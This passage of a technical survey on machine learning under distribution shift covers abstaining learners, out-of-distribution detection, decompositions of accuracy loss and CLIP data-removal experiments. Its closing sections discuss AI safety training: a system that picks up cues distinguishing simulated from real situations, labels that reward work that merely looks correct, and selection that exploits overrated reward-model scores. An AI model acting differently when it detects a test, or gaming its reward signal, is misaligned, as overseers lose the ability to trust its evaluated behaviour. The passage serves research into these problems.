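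*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that a weaker tool, reliable learning, is enough. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs by the label that h assigns them. Within each part, it uses reliable learning to train classifiers that pick out test inputs but almost never training inputs, and it rejects whatever they pick out. The paper also proves that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning.

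The division by label is necessary. In the uncovered version, if shape and background are coded as +1 or −1 and only linear classifiers without a constant term are allowed, every classifier gives opposite answers for a cow on sand and a camel on grass, so none can pick out both. If h uses shape, dividing the pictures by h's labels leaves two groups that each vary only in background. One linear classifier can then pick out the cows on sand, and another the camels on grass.

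PQ learning can still be much harder than ordinary learning. Rules that require several features to be present at once are easy to learn without a shift. But Kalai and Kanade show that an efficient PQ learner for these rules would also give an efficient ordinary learner for rules that join many of them with "or", and finding such a learner is a long-standing open problem.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test sample

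Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a coarser form of abstention. The learner receives the same data as in PQ learning, but either rejects the entire test sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two requirements:

- soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's test error rate is at most ε;
- completeness: if the test inputs come from the training distribution, it accepts.

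A learner that always rejects is sound, and one that always accepts is complete, so requiring both properties rules out these trivial learners. The learner may accept a shifted sample if the shift does not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

The number of examples needed to check directly whether two distributions are close can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithms check only what could affect the classifiers in question. For halfspaces, which are classifiers with a single flat boundary, Klivans and colleagues assume normally distributed training inputs and distinguish two cases.

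If both labels are reasonably common in training, the learner can locate the boundary precisely. It then counts the test inputs that boundaries close to its estimate would label differently. Suppose there are two features and the boundary must pass through the origin, within one degree of the learner's estimate. The possible boundaries give different labels only in two opposite wedges of two degrees each, which contain about 1.1% of the training distribution. If 30% of the test inputs lie in those wedges, the learner rejects the sample.

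If nearly all training examples have the same label, the boundary is far from the centre and the learner can't determine its direction. The learner then assigns the common label everywhere and compares moments, which are averages of products of features, to check that the test inputs don't stretch too far in any direction. For example, the fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3. If the fourth power of the test inputs' component in every direction also averages 3, at most 3/5⁴, or about 0.5%, of the inputs can lie beyond a boundary five standard deviations from the centre.

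Comparing moments also works for other rules, such as small decision trees, if two low-degree polynomials bound the rule from above and below and the average squared gap between them is small on the training inputs. When the moments match, the gap is also small on the test inputs, so a polynomial that fits the training labels well must fit the test labels too. For convex sets with normally distributed training inputs, however, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of features, much faster than for ordinary learning.

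Rejecting a whole test sample is wasteful when only part of it is unfamiliar, yet the first algorithms could do so over a shift much smaller than the tolerated error. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) made the test tolerate shifts of about the same size as that error. They look for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than in training, and remove the test inputs where its square is largest. Their method also gave the first efficient PQ learners for halfspaces with normally distributed training inputs.

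*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter separately to the inputs that the learned classifier labels 0 and those it labels 1, much as Slice-and-Dice does. The method needs only the average gap between the enclosing polynomials to be small, not the average squared gap. This weaker requirement reduces the running time for rules that join s lists of requirements with "or", over d independent binary features that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, from about d^√s to d^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors.

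A PQ learner can always serve as a test of the whole sample. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that a whole-sample test can also be turned into a PQ learner when the learner must work for every training distribution. Suppose a test accepts m training inputs but rejects m test inputs. If test inputs replace the training inputs one at a time, some replacement must change the result from accept to reject. That step gives a weak distinguisher between single test inputs and single training inputs. The algorithm combines many of these distinguishers to divide the input space into regions. It abstains where nearly all the inputs come from Q, and uses the accepted classifiers where the test can't distinguish P from Q.

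The equivalence means that testing whole samples is as hard as PQ learning unless the training distribution has a convenient form. For halfspaces, a learner can avoid this obstacle by requesting the labels of chosen inputs before receiving the test sample. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the framework to networks that predict numbers, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts PQ learning to systems that imitate sequences of actions and must decide when to stop.

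### A certificate for each answer

Both kinds of guarantee limit an error rate and allow some answers to be wrong. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that certify individual answers as correct. The best such learner certifies an answer exactly when every classifier in the class that fits the training data gives that answer. If the true rule is in the class, it is one of those classifiers, so the answer must be right. No learner can safely certify more, because where two classifiers that fit the data disagree, either could be the true rule.

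In the threshold example, the learner certifies its answers for inputs up to 3.9 and from 6.1 upwards. It also certifies the label 1 at an input of 50, far outside the training support, because all thresholds that fit the data agree there. Certification therefore depends on the hypothesis class as well as the support. In the uncovered version with all sixteen classifiers, the learner certifies answers only for the two matched kinds of picture. A large neural network can fit its training data and still give almost any label elsewhere, so requiring every network that fits to agree would leave very few certified answers.

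The certificates can also cover inputs that an attacker may have moved. The learner then reports how far the input could have been moved with the answer still correct for the original. In the threshold example, the learner can certify its answer for the input 8 against any move of less than 1.9, because all inputs within that distance have the certified label 1.

### Limiting the density ratio

A conservative classifier needs only the training error rate and the density ratio r(x), with no assumption about the hypothesis class. It is designed for the worst case, in which the errors lie where they do the most harm. For a chosen limit c, the classifier answers with probability 1 if r(x) is at most c and with probability c/r(x) otherwise. A training error at x then adds at most c times as much to the test error rate as to the training error rate, so the share of test inputs it answers wrongly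 is at most c times the training error rate.

Suppose the training error rate in the covered version is 1%. If the classifier answers every picture, its test error rate could be 9%. With c at 3, it answers one in three mismatched pictures, so it errs on at most 3% of all test pictures but abstains on 60% of all test pictures. In the uncovered version, the ratio for mismatched pictures is infinite, so the classifier always abstains on them.

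The best limit depends on the loss assigned to abstaining. In the covered example, answering everything gives the lowest worst-case loss if an abstention counts more than a tenth as much as a mistake. If it counts between a hundredth and a tenth as much, the best limit is 1/9, and the classifier answers every matched picture and about one in 81 mismatched ones.

With many features, this caution can make a classifier abstain on most inputs. In the earlier example with 1,000 binary features, the supports are identical, but a typical test input has a density ratio of several hundred million. Even with c set to 100, a conservative classifier would classify only about 1% of test inputs.

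A PQ learner that knows more about the rule can do far better on the same data. Suppose it knows that the label equals one of the 1,000 features or its opposite. After 20 training examples, the chance that only the true rule fits is above 99%. The learner can then answer every test input, even one with an unusual combination of features. It is therefore better to abstain only on the unfamiliar inputs whose labels the training data leave undecided than to abstain on all unfamiliar inputs.

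### Changes that a check on inputs misses

None of these methods can detect a change in the labelling rule from the inputs alone. If the hospital in the earlier example changes only its criterion for sepsis, the inputs still come from the training distribution, so completeness requires the learner to accept. Goldwasser and colleagues state that their guarantees assume the labelling rule stays fixed.

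Guarantees that allow labels to change therefore include the joint error λ, which a learner generally can't estimate without labelled test data. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the part of these guarantees that a learner can check. For every classifier g in the class, the learned classifier should disagree with g on the test inputs at most ε more often than g is wrong in training. Applying this to the classifier with the lowest combined training and test error, which is λ, gives a test error of at most λ + ε.

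The standard guarantee for testable learning also adds the lowest training error in the class. If nothing has shifted and the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 5% + 5% = 10%. The standard guarantee then allows an error rate of 15% plus ε, and the new guarantee allows 10% plus ε.

A classifier can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate for people with darker skin, probably because most of their training pictures showed lighter skin. Rejecting the unfamiliar pictures would reduce the errors but deny those people a service that others receive. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning for the task.

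### Out-of-distribution detectors in practice

Most practical detectors of unfamiliar inputs calculate a score from a single trained network instead of searching for alternative classifiers that fit the training data. The score might be the probability of the network's top class or the distance between the input's features and those of the training examples. The detector flags an input as out-of-distribution when that probability is low or that distance is large.

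Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that these scores measure something other than missing support. A familiar picture may get a high uncertainty score only because it is blurred, while an unfamiliar picture may strongly activate a feature that the network uses. For example, if a network relies on the background, a picture of a cow on sand produces high confidence and normal-looking features, so neither kind of detector flags it.

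Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distances could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separating the training classes did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network represented the two similarly.

In tests on networks trained on ImageNet, even a linear classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features could not fully separate the harder sets, so better distance formulas would not solve the whole problem. Keeping only the most useful directions among the features raised the scores of a standard distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which set will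 appear.

Classifiers sometimes label unfamiliar inputs correctly, so a detector can be good at finding unfamiliar inputs but poor at finding mistakes, or the reverse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on both tasks. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar kinds of image. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data. They also trained a model that uses measurements of a network's last layer to choose suitable detectors, without any unfamiliar images for that network. Its choices closed 55% to 80% of the gap between using the best single detector everywhere and using the best detector in each case.

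A developer may care more about a classifier's accuracy on a whole new dataset than about single inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods that predict this accuracy without test labels, using 29 test datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some shifts, such as artificially corrupted images, but none was reliable across the full range of real-world shifts.

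## How much missing support matters in practice

Most of the experiments described so far created missing support on purpose. In ordinary use, accuracy can also fall because difficult inputs become more common or because the labelling rule changes. The remedy depends on the cause, since collecting new kinds of input won't help much if familiar kinds now have different labels.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy into three parts

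Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the rise in error between training and test among these causes. Their method uses a third distribution of inputs, the shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both environments. If an input has probability (or density) p in training and q at test time, its shared probability is proportional to

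pq / (p + q).

This is zero whenever p or q is zero, so the shared distribution contains only inputs that both environments can produce. The method then goes from training to test in three steps:

- familiar inputs: replace the training inputs with the shared inputs, but keep the training labels;
- labelling rule: keep the shared inputs, but replace the training labels with the test labels;
- unfamiliar inputs: keep the test labels, but replace the shared inputs with the test inputs.

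The changes in error over these steps add up to the total change. The part from familiar inputs is large if inputs that are common in both environments are harder than the average training input, and the part from unfamiliar inputs is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that are common at test time but rare or absent in training.

In the covered version of the cow and camel example, pq/(p + q) is 0.45 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.045 for each of the four kinds of picture, so each kind makes up a quarter of the shared distribution. The rule "go by the background" misclassifies 10% of training pictures, 50% of shared pictures and 90% of test pictures. The familiar-input and unfamiliar-input parts of the increase in error are therefore 40 percentage points each, and the labelling part is zero.

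The comparison can also use a summary of the input instead of the whole input. The table shows the results for the same rule when the summary is only the background.

| Version | What the comparison uses | Familiar inputs | Labelling rule | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | whole picture | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Uncovered | whole picture | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Covered | background only | 0 | 80 | 0 |
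| Uncovered | background only | 0 | 90 | 0 |

In the covered version, the training support includes every test input, yet 40 points of the loss are still attributed to unfamiliar inputs. This figure counts inputs that are rare in training as well as those that are absent, so it can overstate the effect of missing support. When the comparison uses only the background, the whole loss is attributed to the labelling rule instead, because a learner that sees only the background faces concept shift.

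To estimate the parts, a developer needs labelled examples from both environments, but far fewer test examples than training a new classifier would take. The developer trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, mixed in equal numbers. If this classifier estimates that an input came from the test distribution with probability t, the example gets weight t if it is a training example and 1 − t if it is a test example. Dividing the sum of the weighted errors by the total weight gives the error on the shared distribution.

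In the covered version, t is 90% for mismatched pictures and 10% for matched ones. Among 100 training pictures, the 10 mismatched ones have a total weight of 9, and so do the 90 matched ones, so the background rule has a weighted error of 50%. No weight can exceed 1 before the division, so the estimate is fairly stable. The effective sample size is 36, compared with 12 when the same pictures are weighted to match the test distribution fully.

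The method needs inputs that the second classifier can't confidently assign to one environment, and with many features these may be rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 binary features, counting the ones separated training inputs from test inputs more than 99.9% of the time. The shared distribution then consists of a few unusual inputs, and the labelling part describes only those. If the supports don't overlap at all, the decomposition is invalid.

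### Census records and satellite images

Cai and colleagues applied the method to census records, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict whether people had jobs. A forest trained on records from West Virginia predicted correctly for 70% of people in that state and 61% of people in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately withheld people's education levels from the forest, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated.

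Withholding a column can change the labelling rule for the columns that remain. Suppose that, among people whose records are otherwise identical, 80% of those with a degree and 40% of those without one have jobs. If 20% of this group in West Virginia and 40% in Maryland have degrees, the employment rates are 48% and 56%. Without the education column, the best prediction is then "no job" in West Virginia and "job" in Maryland, even though education has the same effect in both states.

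Two other tests used training data with too many young people, whose employment is easier to predict because most are still studying. One training set contained only people aged up to 25, while the other also included some older people. In both cases, the test data represented the general population. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and its last two rows come from a separate study of satellite images.

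| Shift | Familiar inputs | Labelling rule | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education withheld | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

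In Maryland, about three quarters of the loss came from the labelling rule. The other two parts are much smaller, and neither is clearly different from zero given standard errors of about 0.7 points. This attribution was a reason to look for a missing column, and a forest trained in West Virginia with the education column reached 70% in Maryland.

When the training data included nobody over 25, unfamiliar inputs caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were only underrepresented, unfamiliar inputs still caused more than two thirds of the drop. However, the training data already contained the necessary examples, and weighting the data to resemble the general population raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. So even when unfamiliar inputs cause most of the drop, a developer may not need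 to collect more data.

These tests mainly show whether the method recovers causes the researchers built in. The satellite images involve a natural shift. The networks classified land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, when the mix of regions was also different. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with domain-adversarial training, which is meant to make the network's features similar in both environments. They ran the decomposition on each network's features from the layer before the output.

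With ordinary training, unfamiliar features accounted for 4.62 of the 7.4 points lost. Domain-adversarial training reduced that part to 1.49 points, but the part due to labelling rose from about zero to 5.29, and the network did no better on the new images. It had made the features more alike by giving similar features to images with different labels, the danger that Johansson and colleagues identified in representations that discard information.

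Both networks classified the same images with the same correct labels. The share of a loss that comes from missing support therefore depends on how one describes the inputs, and it can differ between pixels, learned features and columns in a table.

### Tables with missing columns

Natural shifts in tabular data often resemble the Maryland example. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the labelling rule were the most common kind of shift. Yu and colleagues consider this unsurprising because tables often lack some of the variables that matter.

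Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *When Shift Happens* by considering hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the label. In data on who receives food stamps, for instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and the chance of receiving help. If such a variable changes between environments, the distribution of inputs and the labelling rule can change together, even if a rule that took the hidden variable into account would stay fixed.

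This affects which columns a classifier should use. Reddy and colleagues compared sets of columns on several benchmark datasets using XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method. The narrowest set contained only columns that earlier researchers had confidently judged to be causes of the outcome.

| Columns used | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Clear causes only | 81.24% | 69.92% |
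| Clear and arguable causes | 84.84% | 76.72% |
| All columns | 85.22% | 77.00% |

Restricting the classifier to clear causes lowered performance by about four points in the training environments and seven in new ones. Reddy and colleagues argue that columns which are not causes can stand in for a hidden variable and so make the labelling rule more stable. This is compatible with the preference for few features, because in Aaronson and colleagues' experiment on incomes in California and Texas, accuracy in Texas also rose as the classifier went from eight columns to about 100, and fell only after that. A column can help by carrying information about something unrecorded or harm by supporting an accidental pattern, and its overlap between environments doesn't show which it will do.

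*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) offers weaker evidence about how much each kind of shift reduces accuracy. It tested XGBoost and TabPFN v2, a network pretrained for tabular problems, on nine datasets. Both were more accurate on the datasets with covariate shift than on those with concept shift, but these were different datasets, and some may be harder than others.

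*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of shift on the same problem. Towers at 207 sites record how much carbon dioxide and water ecosystems exchange with the air. The task is to predict these amounts at other places or times from 13 inputs, such as temperature and satellite measurements. One test used later years at the training sites, another used new sites chosen at random, and a third used the 40 sites with the highest average temperature.

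A classifier could tell training inputs from test inputs more easily in each successive test. The best method's typical error in predicting water loss also rose, from 3.9 to 4.7 to 5.6 in the benchmark's units. The change in the relation between inputs and outcomes followed a different order. It was pronounced for later years and the hottest sites, but smaller for random new sites. A site's recorded inputs can thus stay nearly the same while something unrecorded changes, such as the soil or the plants growing under the trees. Fries and colleagues could measure the change in the relation only where training and test inputs overlapped, so their figures don't cover the most unfamiliar conditions.

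### Where a change of rule has no definition

Restricting the comparison to overlapping inputs is necessary. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which looks for the subgroups whose accuracy falls most, starts from a simpler two-part division that first replaces all the training inputs with test inputs under the old labelling rule, and then changes the rule. In the covered version of the cow and camel example, the background rule's extra 80 points of error all come from the change of inputs.

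In the uncovered version, dividing the loss between the change of inputs and the change of rule requires training labels for the mismatched pictures, which don't exist. Depending on which labels we assume, the change of inputs could account for anything from 0 to 90 points, and the change of rule for the rest. Cai and colleagues' method avoids this problem by comparing labels only on shared inputs, but it counts any change of rule elsewhere as part of the loss on unfamiliar inputs. The 90 points in the second row of the first table could come from a classifier that learned the wrong rule or from a rule that differs for mismatched pictures.

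Chen and Xia raised this problem of definition in 2025 and developed their proposed fix in a 2026 paper, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Their method pairs training inputs with nearby test inputs, keeping the average distance within pairs small. A further term spreads the pairings out and ensures that there is only one best solution. The concept shift is then the average difference between the labels in each pair, and it has a definite value even when the supports don't overlap.

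Even a definite value for concept shift may not be enough to tell whether the labeling rule has changed. In the uncovered version, suppose distance is the number of features on which two pictures differ, and the spreading term is very small. Ten percent of the test pictures are matched and pair with training pictures of the same kind. The other 90% are mismatched. A cow on sand, for example, differs by one feature from both a cow on grass and a camel on sand, so the method pairs it with each equally often. Half of the mismatched pictures are therefore paired with a picture that has a different label, which gives a concept shift of about 45%, even though shape determines the label in both the training and test data.

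If the correct test label were the background instead, the value would again be about 45%. Giving shape more weight in the distance would reduce the value for the shape rule to zero, but the developer would have to know in advance that shape matters more.

### Image-text models without the drawings

The effect of missing support is easier to study when researchers can remove certain kinds of examples from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers have done this with CLIP, which is trained on captioned web images. CLIP does well on drawings and other unusual pictures, but its training data contain many such pictures, so a good score may not show that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

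In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of everyday things. They compared each sketch with the most similar picture in the training data. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of sketches with no close match and up to 69% of those with a near copy. Sketches without a close match may also be harder to recognise, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the missing matches.

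To test whether CLIP classified sketches well because its training data contained close matches, researchers removed every training picture that was more similar to a test sketch than any picture in ImageNet, the standard photograph collection. Removing these pictures, about 8.3 million of 201 million, lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.21% to 44.78%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with accuracy similar to CLIP's on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

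The removal left many other drawings in the training data. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, similar sketches of dogs would be removed, but sketches of cats would stay. The experiment therefore mainly created unseen combinations of subject and style, while each style still occurred in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that after a similar removal for several test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were drawings, paintings or other artistic depictions.

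For the 2024 experiment, the researchers labelled 19,000 pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from artistic depictions. They used the classifiers to assemble a set of 57 million pictures, almost all photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on other sets of the same size. They also removed photographs from the art test sets and art from the photograph test sets.

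| Training pictures (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artistic depictions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by art | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random web pictures | 36.99% | 39.58% |

A network trained without art was less than half as accurate on art as one trained on random web pictures, though slightly more accurate on photographs. The proportion of accuracy lost on art was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests that more photographs alone won't close the gap. But 17.81% accuracy is well above chance, so the network still learned something from photographs that applies to drawings.

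The loss was 22 points in this experiment and about 5 in the earlier one. The training and test sets also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the kind of support that was missing. The results still fit those from the controlled grids, where networks performed better on new combinations than on new values.

Training on drawings of some classes doesn't always help a model recognize drawings of other classes. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested CLIP on classes it had not seen in a particular style, after training that included other classes in that style. Performance came much closer to the best achievable when those other classes were not among the possible answers. This may be because a network that has seen only some classes as sketches tends to choose those classes for every sketch. Even with those classes excluded, CLIP performed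 worse than models trained on examples of the tested classes in that style.

### Broadening training until it covers deployment

Replacing 13 million photographs with art more than doubled accuracy on art and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Results like this support a proposal in AI safety to broaden a system's training until it includes every kind of situation the system will face in use. For an assistant, this would mean training on harmful requests, unusual instructions and simulated emergencies as well as ordinary questions. If the system behaves well in all of them, and deployment contains nothing new, the guarantee for support containment would apply.

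Deliberately writing examples of dangerous cases has a practical advantage over waiting for them to occur. If a situation arises once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million random examples for a 95% chance of including it even once. A developer who can write such situations could make them 1% of the training data. They would then be ten thousand times as common in training as in deployment, so the density ratio would be far below one.

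But besides coverage, the system must behave correctly throughout the training support, and the standard for correct behaviour must stay the same. The tabular results show how often a fixed rule fails when relevant information is missing from the inputs. For example, a request for a drug's lethal dose may be appropriate from a doctor and alarming from someone in crisis. If the system receives only the request, more examples of it can't make clear which answer is right.

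Some tasks are also too hard for people to label. A developer may have many long proofs or large programs but nobody who can reliably tell which are correct. If the developer leaves them out, the labelled data cover only tasks that people can check, and if people label them anyway, the labels may record whether the work looks correct instead of whether it is. These two criteria give almost the same labels on easy tasks, just as shape and background agree in the uncovered version, so a system can't learn from easy tasks which one to follow.

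Suppose people can't check 20% of deployment tasks, and two rules that agree on all the training data disagree on half of those tasks. The rules then disagree on 10% of all deployment tasks. By the earlier argument, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 5%, however many easy tasks it sees. It could do better with other information, such as a proof checker that labels hard proofs correctly. It might also happen to prefer the right rule, but the training labels wouldn't confirm this.

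Other situations can't be reproduced faithfully in training. A developer can simulate a power failure or a chance to move a large sum of money, but can't allow the real consequences. Every such training example is therefore simulated, and if anything in the input reveals this, a rule that depends on that cue fits the training data as well as a rule that ignores it. The same problem arises when the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. Adding more simulations of the same kind doesn't help, because they contain the same cue. More realistic simulations help only if they remove the differences that a system could use to tell them from real situations.

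A training set can't cover every case when the conditions of deployment change. People find new uses for a system, and new technologies create situations that nobody thought to simulate. A developer can reduce the harm by adding new cases as they appear or by having the system abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

### Reward models and content filters

A reward model learns from people's judgements to predict how good they will consider an answer. Developers then use its scores to choose answers or to train an assistant. Both uses cause a distribution shift, because they make high-scoring answers more common than they were in the reward model's training data.

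In the simplest case, a system generates n answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score. A particular answer can be selected only if it is among the n candidates, so the density ratio, its probability after selection divided by its original probability, is at most n. If the reward model's training data contained answers from the same source, support containment holds too.

The error can still rise almost as fast as the bound allows. Suppose 1% of answers are bad but score higher than every good answer.

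| Number of candidates | Chance of selecting a bad answer | Limit from the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | none |

Selection favours answers that the reward model overrates, so the model's average accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the selected ones. If people labelled some of the selected answers, and retraining on those labels reduced the share of overrated answers to 0.1%, the chance of a bad choice among 100 candidates would fall from 63% to about 10%. This works only for answers that people can judge. Training an assistant on the reward model's scores can shift the distribution further, because repeated updates can make answers common that the original assistant would almost never have produced. The density ratio then has no fixed limit, unlike in selection from n candidates, where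 it is at most n.

A classifier that filters harmful content faces a different mixture of shifts. New topics, languages and kinds of conversation change its inputs, while a new content policy changes the correct labels for inputs it already knows. A message may also be harmful only because of earlier messages that the filter doesn't see, so the labelling rule varies between settings, as it does with the missing education column. If reviewers label a sample of recent messages, the decomposition of Cai and colleagues could help separate these causes. A large labelling part would suggest updating the labels or giving the filter more context, while a large unfamiliar-input part would suggest adding the kinds of message that training lacked or giving more weight to those that were too rare.
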